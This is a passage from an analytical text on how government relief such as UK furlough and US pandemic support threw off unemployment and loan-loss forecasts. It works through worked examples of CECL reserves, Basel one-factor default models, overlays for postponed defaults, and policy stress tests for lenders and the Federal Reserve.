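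By October 2021, just after furlough closed, the predicted peak in unemployment was down to 5.2%, as The Independent's *UK economy to regain pre-Covid peak at year-end* (2021) reported. That was still too high, as unemployment averaged 4.2% in the financial year to March 2022 and fell to 3.6% later in 2022.

### Separating the virus, the policy and the response

Even with an accurate starting point, an unemployment forecast made in mid-2020 could go wrong in three ways. The virus could do more or less damage to business than expected, the government could change how long it paid wages, or firms could keep more or fewer workers than expected when the payments stopped.

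The institute's two scenarios show roughly how much of its error came from assuming that furlough would end. It forecast unemployment of nearly 10% for late 2020, and would have forecast about 6.5% with furlough extended. The official average was 4.8%. The virus cannot explain the remaining gap, because the institute assumed no new lockdowns, and the ones that winter would have pushed unemployment up. The institute must have overestimated how many jobs firms would cut or had already cut.

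Errors in forecasting the virus and the policy were also connected, because the government extended furlough in response to new restrictions. A forecaster who predicted the extension but not the second wave would have forecast too little unemployment, if the rest of the model was right.

The OBR's March 2021 forecast is a better test of the response to policy, because this time furlough closed when expected. The OBR predicted average unemployment of 5.9% in the financial year to March 2022, 1.7 percentage points above the outcome. The OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2023) shows that output in early 2022 was close to the forecast, so unexpected damage from the virus does not explain the error well. Policy changes after March 2021 were also small, accounting for only £3.8 billion of the £108.6 billion by which the OBR overestimated government borrowing that year. The OBR concluded that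 the support schemes had protected more jobs than it had assumed.

The size of the labour force also mattered, because the change in unemployment in the table is the change in the labour force minus the change in employment.

| Change in the year to March 2022 | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Labour force | +176,000 | +15,000 |
| Employment | −213,000 | +219,000 |
| Unemployment | +389,000 | −204,000 |

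The forecast overstated unemployment by 593,000 people. Employment was 432,000 higher than forecast, and the labour force was 161,000 smaller, which accounts for 27% of the error. More people than expected had stopped looking for work, mainly students and people with long-term illnesses. A forecaster who looked only at the unemployment rate would have given furlough too much credit for the lower unemployment. Furlough probably did not cause people to stop looking for work, since HM Treasury and HMRC found that furloughed employees were no more likely than others to become economically inactive.

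The OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) reassesses the July 2020 scenarios using five years of data. It finds that unemployment rose by less, and for a shorter time, than in the central scenario, "likely partly" because of later extensions to furlough and other support. The fall in labour market participation lasted longer than the OBR had expected, although unexpectedly high immigration added workers. Output ended up between the central and upside scenarios. The OBR considers the scenarios a reasonably accurate guide to the pandemic's short-term effects, which is a fair judgement for output and borrowing but overstates their accuracy on unemployment.

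### Measuring how many jobs furlough saved

HM Treasury and HMRC estimated how furlough affected a worker's chance of being employed by comparing people who had started new jobs just before and just after the scheme's eligibility cut-off dates. Those who started before a cut-off were more likely to be furloughed, but some who started after it were furloughed too, for instance through another job. The effect is therefore roughly the difference in employment rates between the two groups divided by the difference in their furlough rates, the same method as in the student loan experiment.

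In May 2020, 2.4 percentage points more of the eligible group were employed, and about 7 points more had been furloughed. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an effect of about 34 points, meaning that roughly a third of furloughed workers would otherwise have been out of work. For January 2021, the evaluation reports an effect of only 16 points. The government combined this method with a survey of employers and estimated that furlough had protected about 4 million jobs.

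The two figures describe different groups of recent recruits, and the official evaluators could not establish why the effect shrank. But if it shrank because the economy was recovering, fewer jobs depended on the furlough scheme by the time support ended, and a model fitted to the spring of 2020 would have predicted too many job losses.

This also limits what the closure of furlough in September 2021 can show. The scheme was still supporting 1.14 million jobs, and the evaluation found that closing it had very little effect on unemployment, but by then the economy had largely reopened and vacancies were plentiful. The OBR had expected four times as many people to be on furlough at the closure planned for October 2020, in a much weaker economy. The 2021 result therefore cannot rule out that the 15% assumption was about right for the earlier closure.

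### How US banks turn forecasts into reserves

Banks reduce the stated value of their loans by an allowance, often called a loan loss reserve, for the losses they expect. Increasing the reserve reduces profit immediately, before any borrower defaults. Under the old US accounting rule, a bank reserved only for losses that were already probable and that it could estimate. After the 2007 to 2009 recession, critics said this made banks recognise losses too late.

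The replacement, current expected credit loss (CECL), requires a bank to reserve, from the day it makes a loan, for all the losses it expects over the loan's life. The bank must use "reasonable and supportable" economic forecasts for as far ahead as it can justify them, and long-run average conditions after that. The rule doesn't prescribe a model or an economic forecast. It took effect for the largest US banks at the start of 2020, just before the pandemic, while many smaller banks had until 2023 to adopt it.

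A bank can use the earlier default equation to turn a forecast into a reserve. Suppose it has $100 million of three-year loans and loses half the amount owed on each default. The yearly default rate is d = 1 + (1 − r)u, where u is unemployment and r is the share of lost income that relief replaces, normally 0.5. The bank forecasts unemployment for the first two years, uses a long-run average of 6% for the third, and ignores repayments for simplicity.

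Before the crisis, the lender expects 4% unemployment in each of the first two years. The predicted yearly default rates are 3%, 3% and 4%, or 10% in total, so it reserves $5 million. When the crisis arrives, the lender raises its unemployment forecast for those two years to 12% and 10%. The predicted default rates become 7%, 6% and 4%, and the reserve rises to $8.5 million. Unemployment turns out to be only 8% and 5%, and relief raises r to 0.9 for those two years.

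| Unemployment in the first two years | Relief left out of the model | Relief included |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis forecast: 12%, 10% | $8.5 million | $4.1 million |
| Actual: 8%, 5% | $6.25 million | $3.65 million |

The actual loss is $3.65 million, so the bank has reserved $4.85 million too much. Correcting the unemployment forecast first removes $2.25 million of the error, and including relief removes the remaining $2.6 million. If relief is included first, it removes $4.4 million, and correcting the unemployment forecast removes only $0.45 million, because unemployment affects losses less when relief replaces most lost income. A claim that half of an error came from the economic forecast therefore means little unless it gives the order of the corrections.

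### Reserves and losses in 2020 and 2021

*Model Risk Under CECL* (Canals-Cerdá, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia study, compared large consumer lenders that had adopted CECL with those still using the old rule. The switch alone had raised adopters' reserves by about 30% on average. Their reserves then rose faster than the other lenders' and reached a much higher peak in the second quarter of 2020, a quarter before the other lenders' reserves peaked. The pattern was similar for mortgages, credit cards and car loans.

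The expected losses did not occur. Write-offs at US commercial banks fell from levels that were already record lows, and banks cut their reserves sharply in 2021. In the previous recession, write-offs had initially risen faster than reserves.

CECL probably made reserves more sensitive to the gloomy forecasts of early 2020, as its designers intended. Comparing early adopters with lenders under the old rule cannot show exactly how much, because the adopters included the largest and most complex banks, which may have differed in other ways. Lenders under the old rule also increased their reserves, so the adopters were not alone in expecting losses.

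Part of the error came from the economic forecasts. Canals-Cerdá reports that professional forecasters' predictions of US unemployment a year ahead were off by as much as 9 percentage points in the pandemic, when the largest earlier error was 4 points. But even when he ran a car loan model on actual unemployment rates, it predicted a surge in defaults that never came, much as Fritsch and Prescott's model did.

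Like deRitis, Canals-Cerdá attributes this to an omission from the models, in this case government support. Banks could not simply add it, because their historical data contained nothing like the support of 2020 and because governments increased it as the crisis deepened.

Bank staff knew that their models left out government support, and they adjusted the results by hand. Canals-Cerdá reviewed the public reports of ten large banks and found that the banks generally did not count the full benefit of current or possible future support, because they worried that it might end soon or was only postponing defaults. The student loan defaults of 2025 later showed that this worry was reasonable, but for bank lending as a whole it led to reserves well above the losses of the next two years.

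### When a sound forecast misses

The law requires the OBR to base its forecasts on the government's stated policy and bars it from anticipating changes. This helps ministers see what their current plans would lead to. If the OBR had assumed in July 2020 that furlough would continue, its forecasts would not have shown the likely harm from closing the scheme.

These forecasts assume that announced policy will not change. If it does, the outcome no longer tests them directly. Suppose a forecaster correctly works out that unemployment would rise to 10% if a relief scheme closed and stay at 6% if it remained open. The government announces that the scheme will close, so the forecaster publishes 10%. If the government then keeps the scheme open, the published forecast is 4 points too high, even though both of the forecaster's estimates were correct.

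A forecast can also come close because its errors largely cancel out. The OBR found that borrowing in 2024–25 was broadly in line with its July 2020 central scenario as a share of the economy. Yet public spending was £216 billion higher than in the scenario and receipts were £180 billion higher, mainly because of inflation and later policy decisions.

A bank setting reserves, by contrast, must average its forecast losses over the policies that the government might choose. In the example above, its crisis forecast implies losses of $8.5 million without extra relief and $4.1 million with it. If the bank considers the two equally likely, it should reserve $6.3 million, which will be either $2.2 million too low or $2.2 million too high. Low losses in 2020 and 2021 therefore do not prove that the banks' reserves were unreasonable when they set them. Looking at many banks adds little evidence about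 how well they judged policy, because they all faced the same national relief programmes.

### What forecasters need to disclose

Later readers can separate these errors only if forecasters publish enough about their assumptions at the time.

| What to publish | What it helps to check |
|---|---|
| The present level of the outcome, and how the forecaster defines it | Whether the forecast started from the right place |
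| The cut-off date for new policies, and the date relief is due to end | Whether policy changed afterwards |
| The assumed path of output and public health restrictions | Whether the virus did more or less damage than expected |
| The number of people on relief when it ends, and the share expected to lose their jobs or default | Whether people and firms responded as expected |
| Results for at least one other policy | How much a change of policy could explain |
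| For bank reserves, the model's result before manual adjustments, and the weight on each scenario | Whether the model or the judgement was wrong |

The July 2020 scenarios met several of these requirements. The OBR stated that it had closed them to new policies on 26 June, so readers knew that the scenarios excluded the large package announced on 8 July. It also gave the end date for furlough and explained that its unemployment rate included discouraged workers. But all three scenarios used the same end date, so readers could not see what an extension would do. The scenarios also varied both the speed of the recovery and the share of furloughed workers who lost their jobs, so readers could not isolate the effect of either. The institute's pair of forecasts was more useful for judging the effect of a policy change, because only the policy differed between them.

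Forecasters should also keep a working copy of the model so they can later rerun it with the policy and economic conditions that occurred. The difference between the original forecast and the new run is the error from those inputs, and the remaining error comes from the model, its starting data or chance. The OBR publishes a similar breakdown for borrowing, with separate figures for policy changes, economic conditions and other errors. Its 2026 evaluation has no such breakdown for the unemployment scenarios, so it does not quantify how much of the improvement came from extending furlough.

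## Adding relief to a loan loss model

To rerun an old forecast with the relief that actually arrived, a bank needs a model that can represent relief. In Canals-Cerdá's ideal model, defaults depend on the borrowers, the economy and a third term for government assistance. Past data are a poor guide to that third term, so lenders have to bring in information from outside the fitted model. They can add a policy factor to the model's description of the economy, adjust the model's output, or change its input data.

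### A policy factor in the one-factor model

International bank capital rules, known as the Basel rules, rest on a model in which a single number, Y, describes the state of the economy. Y follows a standard normal distribution. It averages 0, is negative in recessions, and falls below −2 in about one year in 44. The model describes each borrower's finances as

A = √ρ × Y + √(1 − ρ) × luck

Luck is the borrower's own fortune, another standard normal number that has nothing to do with the economy. The correlation ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the economy matters. The borrower defaults if A falls below a threshold. For the long-run default rate to equal PD, that threshold must be Φ⁻¹(PD), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal number falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses the calculation. For a given Y, the borrower defaults only if luck is bad enough to bring A below the threshold,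 so:

default probability given Y = Φ((Φ⁻¹(PD) − √ρ × Y) / √(1 − ρ))

Suppose PD is 2% and ρ is 0.15. In a severe recession with Y at −2, the expression inside the outer brackets is about −1.39, and the default probability is 8.3%. If government support lifts Y to −0.5, the expression falls to −2.02 and the default probability to 2.2%. The support prevents almost three-quarters of the defaults.

The same support would lower the default probability of a borrower with a PD of 10% from 29% to 12%. This fall is larger in percentage points but proportionally smaller. Canals-Cerdá found a similar pattern in car loans. Default rates fell most among the riskiest borrowers during the pandemic, but his pre-pandemic model's errors were proportionally largest among the safest. The formula cannot represent relief that reaches only some borrowers, because a single Y moves everyone's default probability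 in the same direction and leaves their ranking unchanged.

### Estimating the factor from recent errors

In *Modeling credit risk in the presence of central bank and government intervention*, Engelmann splits Y into an economic part and a part due to government and central bank support. He fitted a model of US mortgage defaults to data from 2000 to 2019, using the previous quarter's unemployment and house price growth. For each quarter of 2020, he then calculated the Y that the model implied and the Y that would have produced the actual default rate, and took the difference as his estimate of support.

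| Quarter of 2020 | Predicted default rate | Actual default rate | Estimated support |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.29% | 1.17% | 0.13 |
| Second | 1.33% | 1.08% | 0.28 |
| Third | 8.91% | 0.96% | 3.47 |
| Fourth | 3.70% | 0.65% | 2.44 |

In ordinary years, the two versions of Y differed by at most about 0.75. Engelmann goes too far in attributing larger gaps entirely to intervention, because the gap in 2020 also reflects everything else that was unusual about that year, such as the lockdowns.

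To forecast, experts choose a future path for support, and the lender adds it to the Y that the economic model predicts. Engelmann rounded support at the end of 2020 to 2.0 and tried several paths for 2021, using actual unemployment and house price figures.

| Path of support | Default rate, first quarter of 2021 | Second quarter of 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| No support | 2.68% | 2.26% |
| Falls by 0.5 a quarter | 0.91% | 1.11% |
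| Stays at 2.0 | 0.62% | 0.50% |
| Actual | 0.42% | 0.33% |

Adding government support to the model removed most of the error, but the test was easy, because a forecaster who assumed that defaults would stay at the previous quarter's 0.65% would have done almost as well in the first quarter. Like Hendry's intercept correction, the method carries a recent error forward, but experts decide how quickly the error should fade. Both methods are weak at the start of a programme, and Engelmann accepts that his model would do badly until the effect of support had been visible for two or three quarters.

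If benefits replace a share of lost pay, the factor should also be larger when more people have lost their jobs, because the benefits then prevent more defaults. Engelmann's estimate was 3.5 for the quarter after unemployment averaged 13%, and 2.4 for the quarter after it averaged about 9%. A lender that estimated the factor in a mild recession and reused it in a severe one would therefore probably predict too many defaults, if the government replaced lost pay just as generously.

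Engelmann says his method suits payments that help borrowers keep up with their loans, but not payment pauses, which give the bank less information without improving anyone's ability to pay. His own example, however, includes payment pauses. In 2020, US law let homeowners with federally backed mortgages suspend payments for up to a year, and lenders could not report a loan as delinquent if it had been current when the suspension began. He estimated support from mortgage defaults, so part of his estimate must reflect missed payments that did not count as defaults.

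### Prevented and postponed defaults

An overlay adjusts a model's output for something the model leaves out. In *Adjusting loss forecasts for the impacts of government assistance and loan forbearance*, Breeden (2020) proposed a systematic way to build one. He kept the models that had overpredicted losses and treated their forecasts as an upper bound on what losses would have been without support. The overlay represents the short-term and long-term effects of relief through a few parameters, which managers set by judgement or simulation. He demonstrated the method on loan data that US banks and credit unions report to their regulators.

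The unadjusted forecast is a useful starting point but not a strict upper bound on losses. If a lender runs its model on actual unemployment and house prices, those inputs already reflect some of the benefits of relief, because households that received help kept spending and did not have to sell their homes. Without relief, both inputs might have been worse.

The simplest version of such an overlay needs two parameters. Let F(t) be the unadjusted forecast for a half-year, s(t) the share of those defaults that relief stops at the time, and q the fraction of the stopped defaults that happen a year later instead. Then:

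defaults(t) = F(t) × (1 − s(t)) + q × s(t − 2) × F(t − 2)

In the following invented case, relief lasts for a year and stops half of all defaults while it runs.

| Half-year | Unadjusted forecast | All stopped defaults prevented (q = 0) | 40% postponed (q = 0.4) | All postponed (q = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, relief | 400 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 2, relief | 300 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| 3, no relief | 100 | 100 | 180 | 300 |
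| 4, no relief | 100 | 100 | 160 | 250 |
| Total | 900 | 550 | 690 | 900 |

The last three columns are identical for the whole first year, so the lender cannot estimate q from defaults during the relief period. But at a loss of $5,000 per default, the lender needs $1 million for the second year if relief prevented the defaults and $2.75 million if relief only postponed them.

The type of relief gives some indication of q. A benefit cheque that covers an instalment removes it for good, whereas a payment pause leaves it owing. A pause can still prevent a default if the borrower finds work before the pause ends.

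Federal Reserve staff faced this uncertainty in *The Pandemic's Impact on Credit Risk* (Byun, Game and colleagues, 2021), which asked whether the damage to banks had been averted or merely delayed. At banks with assets of between $1 billion and $100 billion, loans with modified terms reached about 10% of all loans in the second quarter of 2020, roughly ten times the previous record. By early 2021 the share had dropped to about 3% as the labour market recovered. The drop is a hopeful sign for q, but the condition of the remaining modified loans was hard to see, and a loan that left the count had not necessarily been repaid. In earlier downturns, banks had generally modified loans after borrowers fell behind. In 2020 they often modified them before that happened, so a model trained to treat modification as a sign of existing trouble would have been wrong about those loans.

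Simulation can supply the parameters, but the results depend on its assumptions. In a 2020 simulation described by the Richmond Fed, total write-offs ranged from $420 billion to $1.1 trillion depending on how the economic shocks unfolded. Mortgage forbearance did more than student loan forbearance to reduce borrowers' payment problems.

Overlays also leave managers a lot of discretion. Any q from 0 to 1 fits the first year of the example, and a lower q lets the bank report a higher profit. Banks still relied on overlays in 2020, partly because replacing a model is slow. Canals-Cerdá cites a finding that US banks take 12 weeks on average just to validate one of their most important models. If a bank states s and q separately, instead of only cutting its forecast by 30%, an auditor can at least compare each with later outcomes.

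### Income and unpaid loans as inputs

Better inputs would reduce the need for overlays. deRitis recommended training models on household income, but he listed several difficulties. Wages are the easiest income to measure but leave out a lot of what households receive, interest and rental income are volatile, some sources report income before tax and others after it, and the figures can arrive late.

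The income measure has to include government transfers. *Why is the Default Rate So Low?* (Dettling and Lambie-Hanson, 2021) shows that Americans' total income rose during the pandemic if transfers are counted, but fell if they are excluded. Unemployment benefits replace about 40% of workers' pay in a typical recession, but during the pandemic most unemployed workers received more in benefits than they had earned.

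An income variable fitted to ordinary years may still understate the effect of relief. Engelmann tried a mortgage model with unemployment and income growth, which predicted a default rate of 5.3% for the third quarter of 2020, more than five times the actual rate. The income variable did lower the forecast. With unemployment at 13% and no income growth, his equation would have predicted a default rate of nearly 14%. But national income had previously risen and fallen for many reasons unrelated to job loss, so the model gave it little weight. National income totals also include cheques sent to people with no mortgage.

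A lender that cannot refit its model quickly can change the unemployment figure it enters. deRitis calls this an "effective unemployment rate". In the default equation used throughout, with r as the share of lost income replaced and 0.5 as its usual value, it would be:

effective unemployment = unemployment × (1 − r) / 0.5

With 12% unemployment and r at 0.9, the effective rate is 2.4%. The old model, d = 1 + 0.5u, then correctly predicts 2.2% default. When benefits exceed lost pay, as they did for most unemployed Americans in 2020, the formula gives a negative unemployment rate, so the lender must set a floor by judgement. deRitis also warned that auditors may object more to altered inputs than to an openly documented adjustment to the output.

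Sengupta and Wheeler (2024), in *Credit card loss forecasting*, tested other changes to the inputs. They built models like those of large US card issuers on data from 2008 to 2018 and applied them to 2019 to 2021. Two changes reduced the errors significantly: adding economic measures beyond the labour market, and adjusting the inputs to reflect sustained changes rather than brief swings. The second change would help when unemployment spikes and soon falls again. But they chose it knowing what had happened in 2020, and it could delay the models' response to a sudden, lasting recession.

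The outcome that a model predicts may need correcting too. Dettling and Lambie-Hanson counted borrowers as not paying if they were delinquent, in forbearance, or both. They identified forbearance from loans with a balance but no payment due, and from codes that lenders add to credit records. On this measure, non-payment on mortgages and car loans closely followed unemployment in 2020, although recorded delinquency fell. Much of the old relationship between unemployment and non-payment had therefore survived, but the way lenders reported unpaid loans hid it.

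Dettling and Lambie-Hanson also compared changes in non-payment with changes in income support across states. Support varied partly because an extra $600 a week replaces more of a low wage than of a high one. Where support was one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation) more generous, non-payment was about 2 percentage points lower, or roughly a quarter. The comparison allowed for unemployment, infections, lockdown rules and fixed differences between states. This is some of the most direct evidence for including relief in a loan model, though they caution that it is a correlation and that unmeasured differences could explain part of it. It cannot show how well forbearance prevents default, because borrowers in forbearance count as not paying.

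A loss forecast should treat forbearance as a separate category, since some borrowers take it as a precaution and will resume payments. The four-state car loan model could include it as a fifth state, with its own chances of returning to normal payments or defaulting. Suppose 1,000 loans are marked as current, of which 900 are being paid and 100 are in forbearance. If 1% of the first group and 20% of the second default after relief ends, there will be 29 defaults. A model that applies the 1% rate to all 1,000 loans predicts 10.

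A forbearance flag is informative only if borrowers had to ask for help. Dettling and Lambie-Hanson left out student loans because the pause on those payments was automatic. For those loans, the lender could keep the last payment status from before the pause and mark the paused months as missing, so that the model does not count them as successful repayment.

### Training on data from the relief period

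When a lender refits its model, it must decide how to handle data from the relief period. Suppose half its data come from ordinary times, when d = 1 + 0.5u, and half from a relief period, when d = 1 + 0.1u. Unemployment averages 8% in both periods and varies by the same amount. The table shows the prediction under each choice for a later recession with 14% unemployment.

| Treatment of the relief period | Forecast without relief | Forecast with the same relief |
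|---|---|---|
| Drop it | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| Keep it unchanged | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| Add a dummy that shifts the default rate | 6.8% | 3.6% |
| Let the dummy also change the effect of unemployment | 8.0% | 2.4% |
| True rate | 8.0% | 2.4% |

Keeping the relief period in the data unchanged gives the wrong answer both with and without relief. A dummy that only shifts the default rate, like the one Fritsch and Prescott tried for car loans, still averages the effects of unemployment under the two conditions. Dropping the period preserves the ordinary relationship but discards everything the lender could learn about relief.

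The Federal Reserve's *Proposed Model Changes for 2026 Stress Test* (2025) treats each of three types of loan differently. For credit cards, it would add data up to June 2023, with a pandemic indicator that changes the effect of rising unemployment. Without the indicator, according to the proposal, the model would become much less sensitive to unemployment and less able to assess a severe recession. The extra years could still improve the model's estimates of how other factors, such as credit scores, affect default.

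For mortgages, the proposal excludes the pandemic period when estimating how long a lender takes to sell a home after default. Foreclosure bans had made sales take much longer, and the Federal Reserve thought such long delays unlikely to recur in a future crisis. That judgment is partly a forecast of policy, and it would be wrong if a future government banned foreclosures again.

The corporate loan model keeps the pandemic data but replaces measures such as unemployment and output with the extra interest that companies with a middling BBB credit rating pay on their bonds. Measures of real activity often had unstable or implausible effects once the sample included 2020. Bond investors take expected government support into account when they set prices, which may be why this measure gave more reliable results. Household lending has no equally direct market price.

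The choice of treatment also affects how to interpret the main validation results published since 2025. Canals-Cerdá used a decision tree to sort car loans into eight groups by credit score and loan size, then modelled how defaults in each group varied with unemployment. The groups ranked borrowers consistently, with an AUC between 0.81 and 0.84 for each year's loans from 2001 to 2020. A version fitted to loans made up to 2017 produced the false surge in pandemic defaults mentioned earlier.

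Two alternatives did much better. One added loans issued up to 2020 to the training data, and the other left out all economic variables. In a separate test on credit cards, leaving out unemployment also gave better forecasts during the pandemic, although the model with unemployment had responded faster in the 2007 to 2009 recession.

Canals-Cerdá presents refitting as an improvement, and it is one for forecasting while relief continues. But his refitted car loan model gave almost the same forecasts as the one without economic variables, which suggests that refitting had removed most of the effect of unemployment. The Federal Reserve's indicator is meant to prevent this. He also refitted the model on data from part of the period he used to judge it, so its good fit does not show that it would predict losses after relief ends or under a different programme.

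Engelmann found the same conflict between short-term accuracy and usefulness in a crisis. A model based on the previous quarter's default rate and house prices predicted mortgage default rates within 0.4 percentage points of the actual rates throughout 2020. For a hypothetical crisis in which house prices fell about as far as in 2007 to 2009 and unemployment was even higher than it was then, the model predicted a default rate of little more than 3%, only slightly above the long-run average of 2.6%.

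The Federal Reserve did not use its new card model in 2026. It generally kept the previous year's models while it considered public comments (Federal Reserve, 2026), including a card default model that contained no data from 2020 or later. In September it voted to seek comments on its models and scenarios every year (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Outsiders will therefore have a regular chance to challenge choices such as which years of data to exclude.

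### One episode and unchanged borrowers

All these estimates of large-scale household relief come from the same two years. An indicator fitted to those years measures the combined effect of that period's cheques, benefits and payment pauses, and cannot separate them. If the next government offers a payment pause without larger benefits, the lender cannot use the indicator to decide how much of the estimated effect to keep.

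The adjustments also assume that borrowers are the same after relief as before it. When Engelmann's support factor fades to zero, the old relationship returns in full, so the model in the earlier default example forecasts 6% even if borrowers have saved less and the true rate is 7.5%. Using an effective unemployment rate or an indicator that switches off gives the same 6%.

The overlay is the easiest of these to adapt. With q at 1, relief only postpones defaults, and the total equals the unadjusted forecast. A value above 1 would mean that relief eventually caused more defaults than it stopped, as could happen if people borrowed heavily during a payment pause. In the invented case, a q of 1.2 raises defaults in the second year from 550 to 620. To justify that number, the lender would need evidence from outside its default records, such as how much its customers borrowed from other lenders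 while their payments were suspended.

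## Stress-testing a forecast against policies it has not seen

An adjustment fitted to 2020 and 2021 cannot tell a lender what the next relief programme will be or how borrowers will react to it. But the lender can find out how wrong its forecast would be under different programmes, and whether the errors would change what it does. Stress tests usually do this for the economy, by calculating results under a severe hypothetical recession. To do it for policy, a forecaster can follow five steps:

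1. List the policies that the forecast assumes.
2. Fit the model without any data from one policy regime, then test it on that regime.
3. Change the relief while holding the economy fixed.
4. Change how people respond to the relief.
5. Report the range of results and any decision that depends on it.

### Listing the assumed policies

A few policies may be inputs to the model, but most affect it only through the data. Suppose a lender has car loan records from 2015 to 2023 and wants to forecast defaults in 2027.

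| Policy | In the training data | Assumed for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment benefits | Ordinary, except in 2020 and 2021 | Ordinary |
| Federal student loan payments | Due until March 2020, then paused until October 2023 | Due |
| Missed student loan payments | Missing from credit records after March 2020 | Recorded |

The last two rows already show a mismatch, because some borrowers in the data had no student loan payments, while borrowers in 2027 will have them. The first row belongs on the list even though it appears to match, because Congress could change benefits before 2027.

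### Leaving out a whole regime

Modellers often test on a random tenth of their data, which can completely hide a model's failure under a new policy. In the earlier default equation, d = 1 + k(1 − r)u, r is the share of lost income that relief replaces and k is borrowers' fragility. Suppose half the data come from years with r at 0.5 and half from years with r at 0.9, and the model has an indicator for the years with extra relief. At 10% unemployment, it correctly predicts 6% default without the extra relief and 2% with it, so it does very well on the random tenth. If the government then cuts r to 0.2, the model still predicts 6%, but the true rate is 9%.

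Leaving the whole relief period out of the fitting data gives a more realistic measure of the model's error. A model fitted only to the ordinary years predicts 6% for the relief years, 4 points too high. That error is a rough guide to how far off the forecast could be under an unfamiliar programme of similar size.

A lender with data from several programmes can learn more by including r as an input, fitting the model to all but one programme, and then giving it the true r for the one left out. Suppose that programme replaced 70% of lost income. With k at 1, the model predicts 4% default at 10% unemployment. If the actual rate was 4.9%, the change in r cannot explain the difference, so k must have been about 1.3 unless the model omits some other factor.

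The lender should divide the data by when outcomes occurred as well as by when it made the loans. For a loan made in September 2019, a twelve-month default measure includes six months of the pandemic. Rau and Shuaib's UK data had the same problem.

Most lenders have only one episode of large household relief to leave out of training and test on. That test can show that a model fails, but a single pass is weak evidence that the model will work under a different relief policy.

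### A grid of relief and responses

The next two steps vary r and k separately. This grid gives the default rate at 10% unemployment:

| Share of lost income replaced | Less fragile borrowers (k = 0.8) | As before (k = 1) | More fragile borrowers (k = 1.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.4% | 9.0% | 11.4% |
| 50% | 5.0% | 6.0% | 7.5% |
| 90% | 1.8% | 2.0% | 2.3% |

With k at 1, the default rate ranges from 2% to 9% in the same recession, but lowering unemployment from 10% to 6% while r stays at 0.5 reduces the default rate only from 6% to 4%. A lender that tested several recessions under a single relief policy would therefore miss most of the range of default rates.

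Fragility has little effect on the default rate when relief is generous. The rate varies by half a point across the bottom row, compared with four points across the top row. A lender that studied borrowers only during a generous programme might conclude that changes in their behaviour were unimportant, then be badly surprised when the programme ended.

Holding unemployment fixed isolates the effect of relief on borrowers, but relief also affects unemployment, as in Lenoël and colleagues' furlough forecasts. So the lender should also test cases in which both change. If cutting r to 0.2 also raised unemployment from 10% to 12%, for instance by reducing household spending, the default rate would be 10.6% instead of 9%.

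How plausible each cell is depends on the order of events. Borrowers are more likely to have a k of 1.3 after a long and generous programme, so the case to examine most closely is a sharp cut in relief after such a programme.

### Lending decisions and their side effects

The range matters only if it could change a decision. Suppose 1,000 applicants each want to borrow 1,000 for a year, this time at 5% interest, and the lender again loses 600 on every default. The lender breaks even at a default rate of about 7.7%.

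| Share of lost income replaced | Profit with k = 1 | Profit with k = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −8,500 | −24,100 |
| 50% | 11,000 | 1,250 |
| 90% | 37,000 | 35,050 |

The lender should approve the loans if relief replaces at least half of lost income and refuse them if it replaces a fifth. Fragility changes how much the lender makes or loses, but not whether it should lend.

That conclusion leaves out the effect of refusing. Suppose the applicants are existing customers who need the money to get through the recession, and refusing all of them would push 20 into default on older debts, costing the lender 600 each, or 12,000 in total. If relief replaces a fifth of lost income, the lender loses less by approving the loans when k is 1, but less by refusing them when k is 1.3. The decision now depends on fragility, which made no difference before. The figure of 20 is also uncertain and probably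 depends on relief, so the lender should vary it too.

An employment service can test its decisions in the same way. Suppose counselling costs 1,000 euros per jobseeker, and each case of long-term unemployment it prevents saves 12,000 euros. Counselling 1,000 jobseekers then pays for itself if it prevents at least 84 cases.

| | Cases prevented if counselling cuts risk by a fifth | Cases prevented if it cuts risk by a tenth |
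|---|---|---|
| Furlough continues, 30% risk | 60 | 30 |
| Furlough closes, 50% risk | 100 | 50 |

Only one of the four cases justifies the cost. When furlough ends, more people need help but also compete for the same vacancies, which may make counselling less effective. The service could waste money on counselling even if its profiling model predicted the 50% risk perfectly.

Even the favourable case may be too optimistic. If a fifth of the jobseekers helped by counselling take jobs that other unemployed people would have got, the net number of cases prevented drops from 100 to 80, which is not enough. A test that follows only the people who receive counselling would not show this.

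### The Federal Reserve's test of large banks

The main official exercise of this kind in the United States is the Federal Reserve's annual stress test of banks with at least $100 billion in assets. The Fed writes a recession scenario, collects detailed data on each bank's loans and investments, and uses its own models to project the bank's income, losses and capital. Its *2025 Supervisory Stress Test Methodology* (2025) explains that the Fed generally fits each model to data from many banks, so two banks with the same loans receive the same projected losses.

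The results affect how much capital a bank must have. Each bank's stress capital buffer is the fall in its main capital ratio from the start of the scenario to the lowest point, plus a year of planned dividends as a share of risk-weighted assets. If the ratio fell from 12% to 9.5% and the dividends came to 0.5%, the buffer would be 3%. An error in the projected losses therefore changes the requirement and can change how much the bank lends.

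In the 2026 scenario, unemployment rises by nearly 5.5 percentage points to 10%, house prices fall by about 30% and commercial property prices by 39%, according to RegReport's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026). Share prices fall by about 58%. The recession starts when investors abruptly become less willing to take risks.

The Federal Reserve writes such scenarios by first choosing a path for unemployment and then making other measures of activity broadly consistent with it. Its *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) describes this as modelling the scenario on American recessions since the Second World War, in which total incomes typically fell. But Americans' total income, including government transfers, rose in 2020, as Dettling and Lambie-Hanson showed. A scenario modelled on the older recessions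 therefore also roughly reflects their relief policies, even though its main assumptions do not include a benefit level or a payment pause.

### Where relief enters the models

Relief affects the Federal Reserve's loan models mainly through their fitted coefficients. The clearest example is the credit card model the Fed proposed in October 2025, which includes a pandemic indicator. A scenario for a future recession would presumably leave the indicator off, so the model would apply the relationship from the other years in its data, when unemployed people received ordinary benefits. The coefficient on unemployment already includes the effect of those benefits, just as the 0.5 in d = 1 + 0.5u includes an r of 0.5, so nobody has to enter a benefit level.

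The model would also have to extrapolate the effect of a 5.5-point rise in unemployment without special relief from years in which unemployment mostly fell or changed little. According to the Federal Reserve, the model's bank data run from June 2013 to June 2023. American unemployment fell for most of the period before the pandemic, and the one large rise came in 2020, when the indicator applies.

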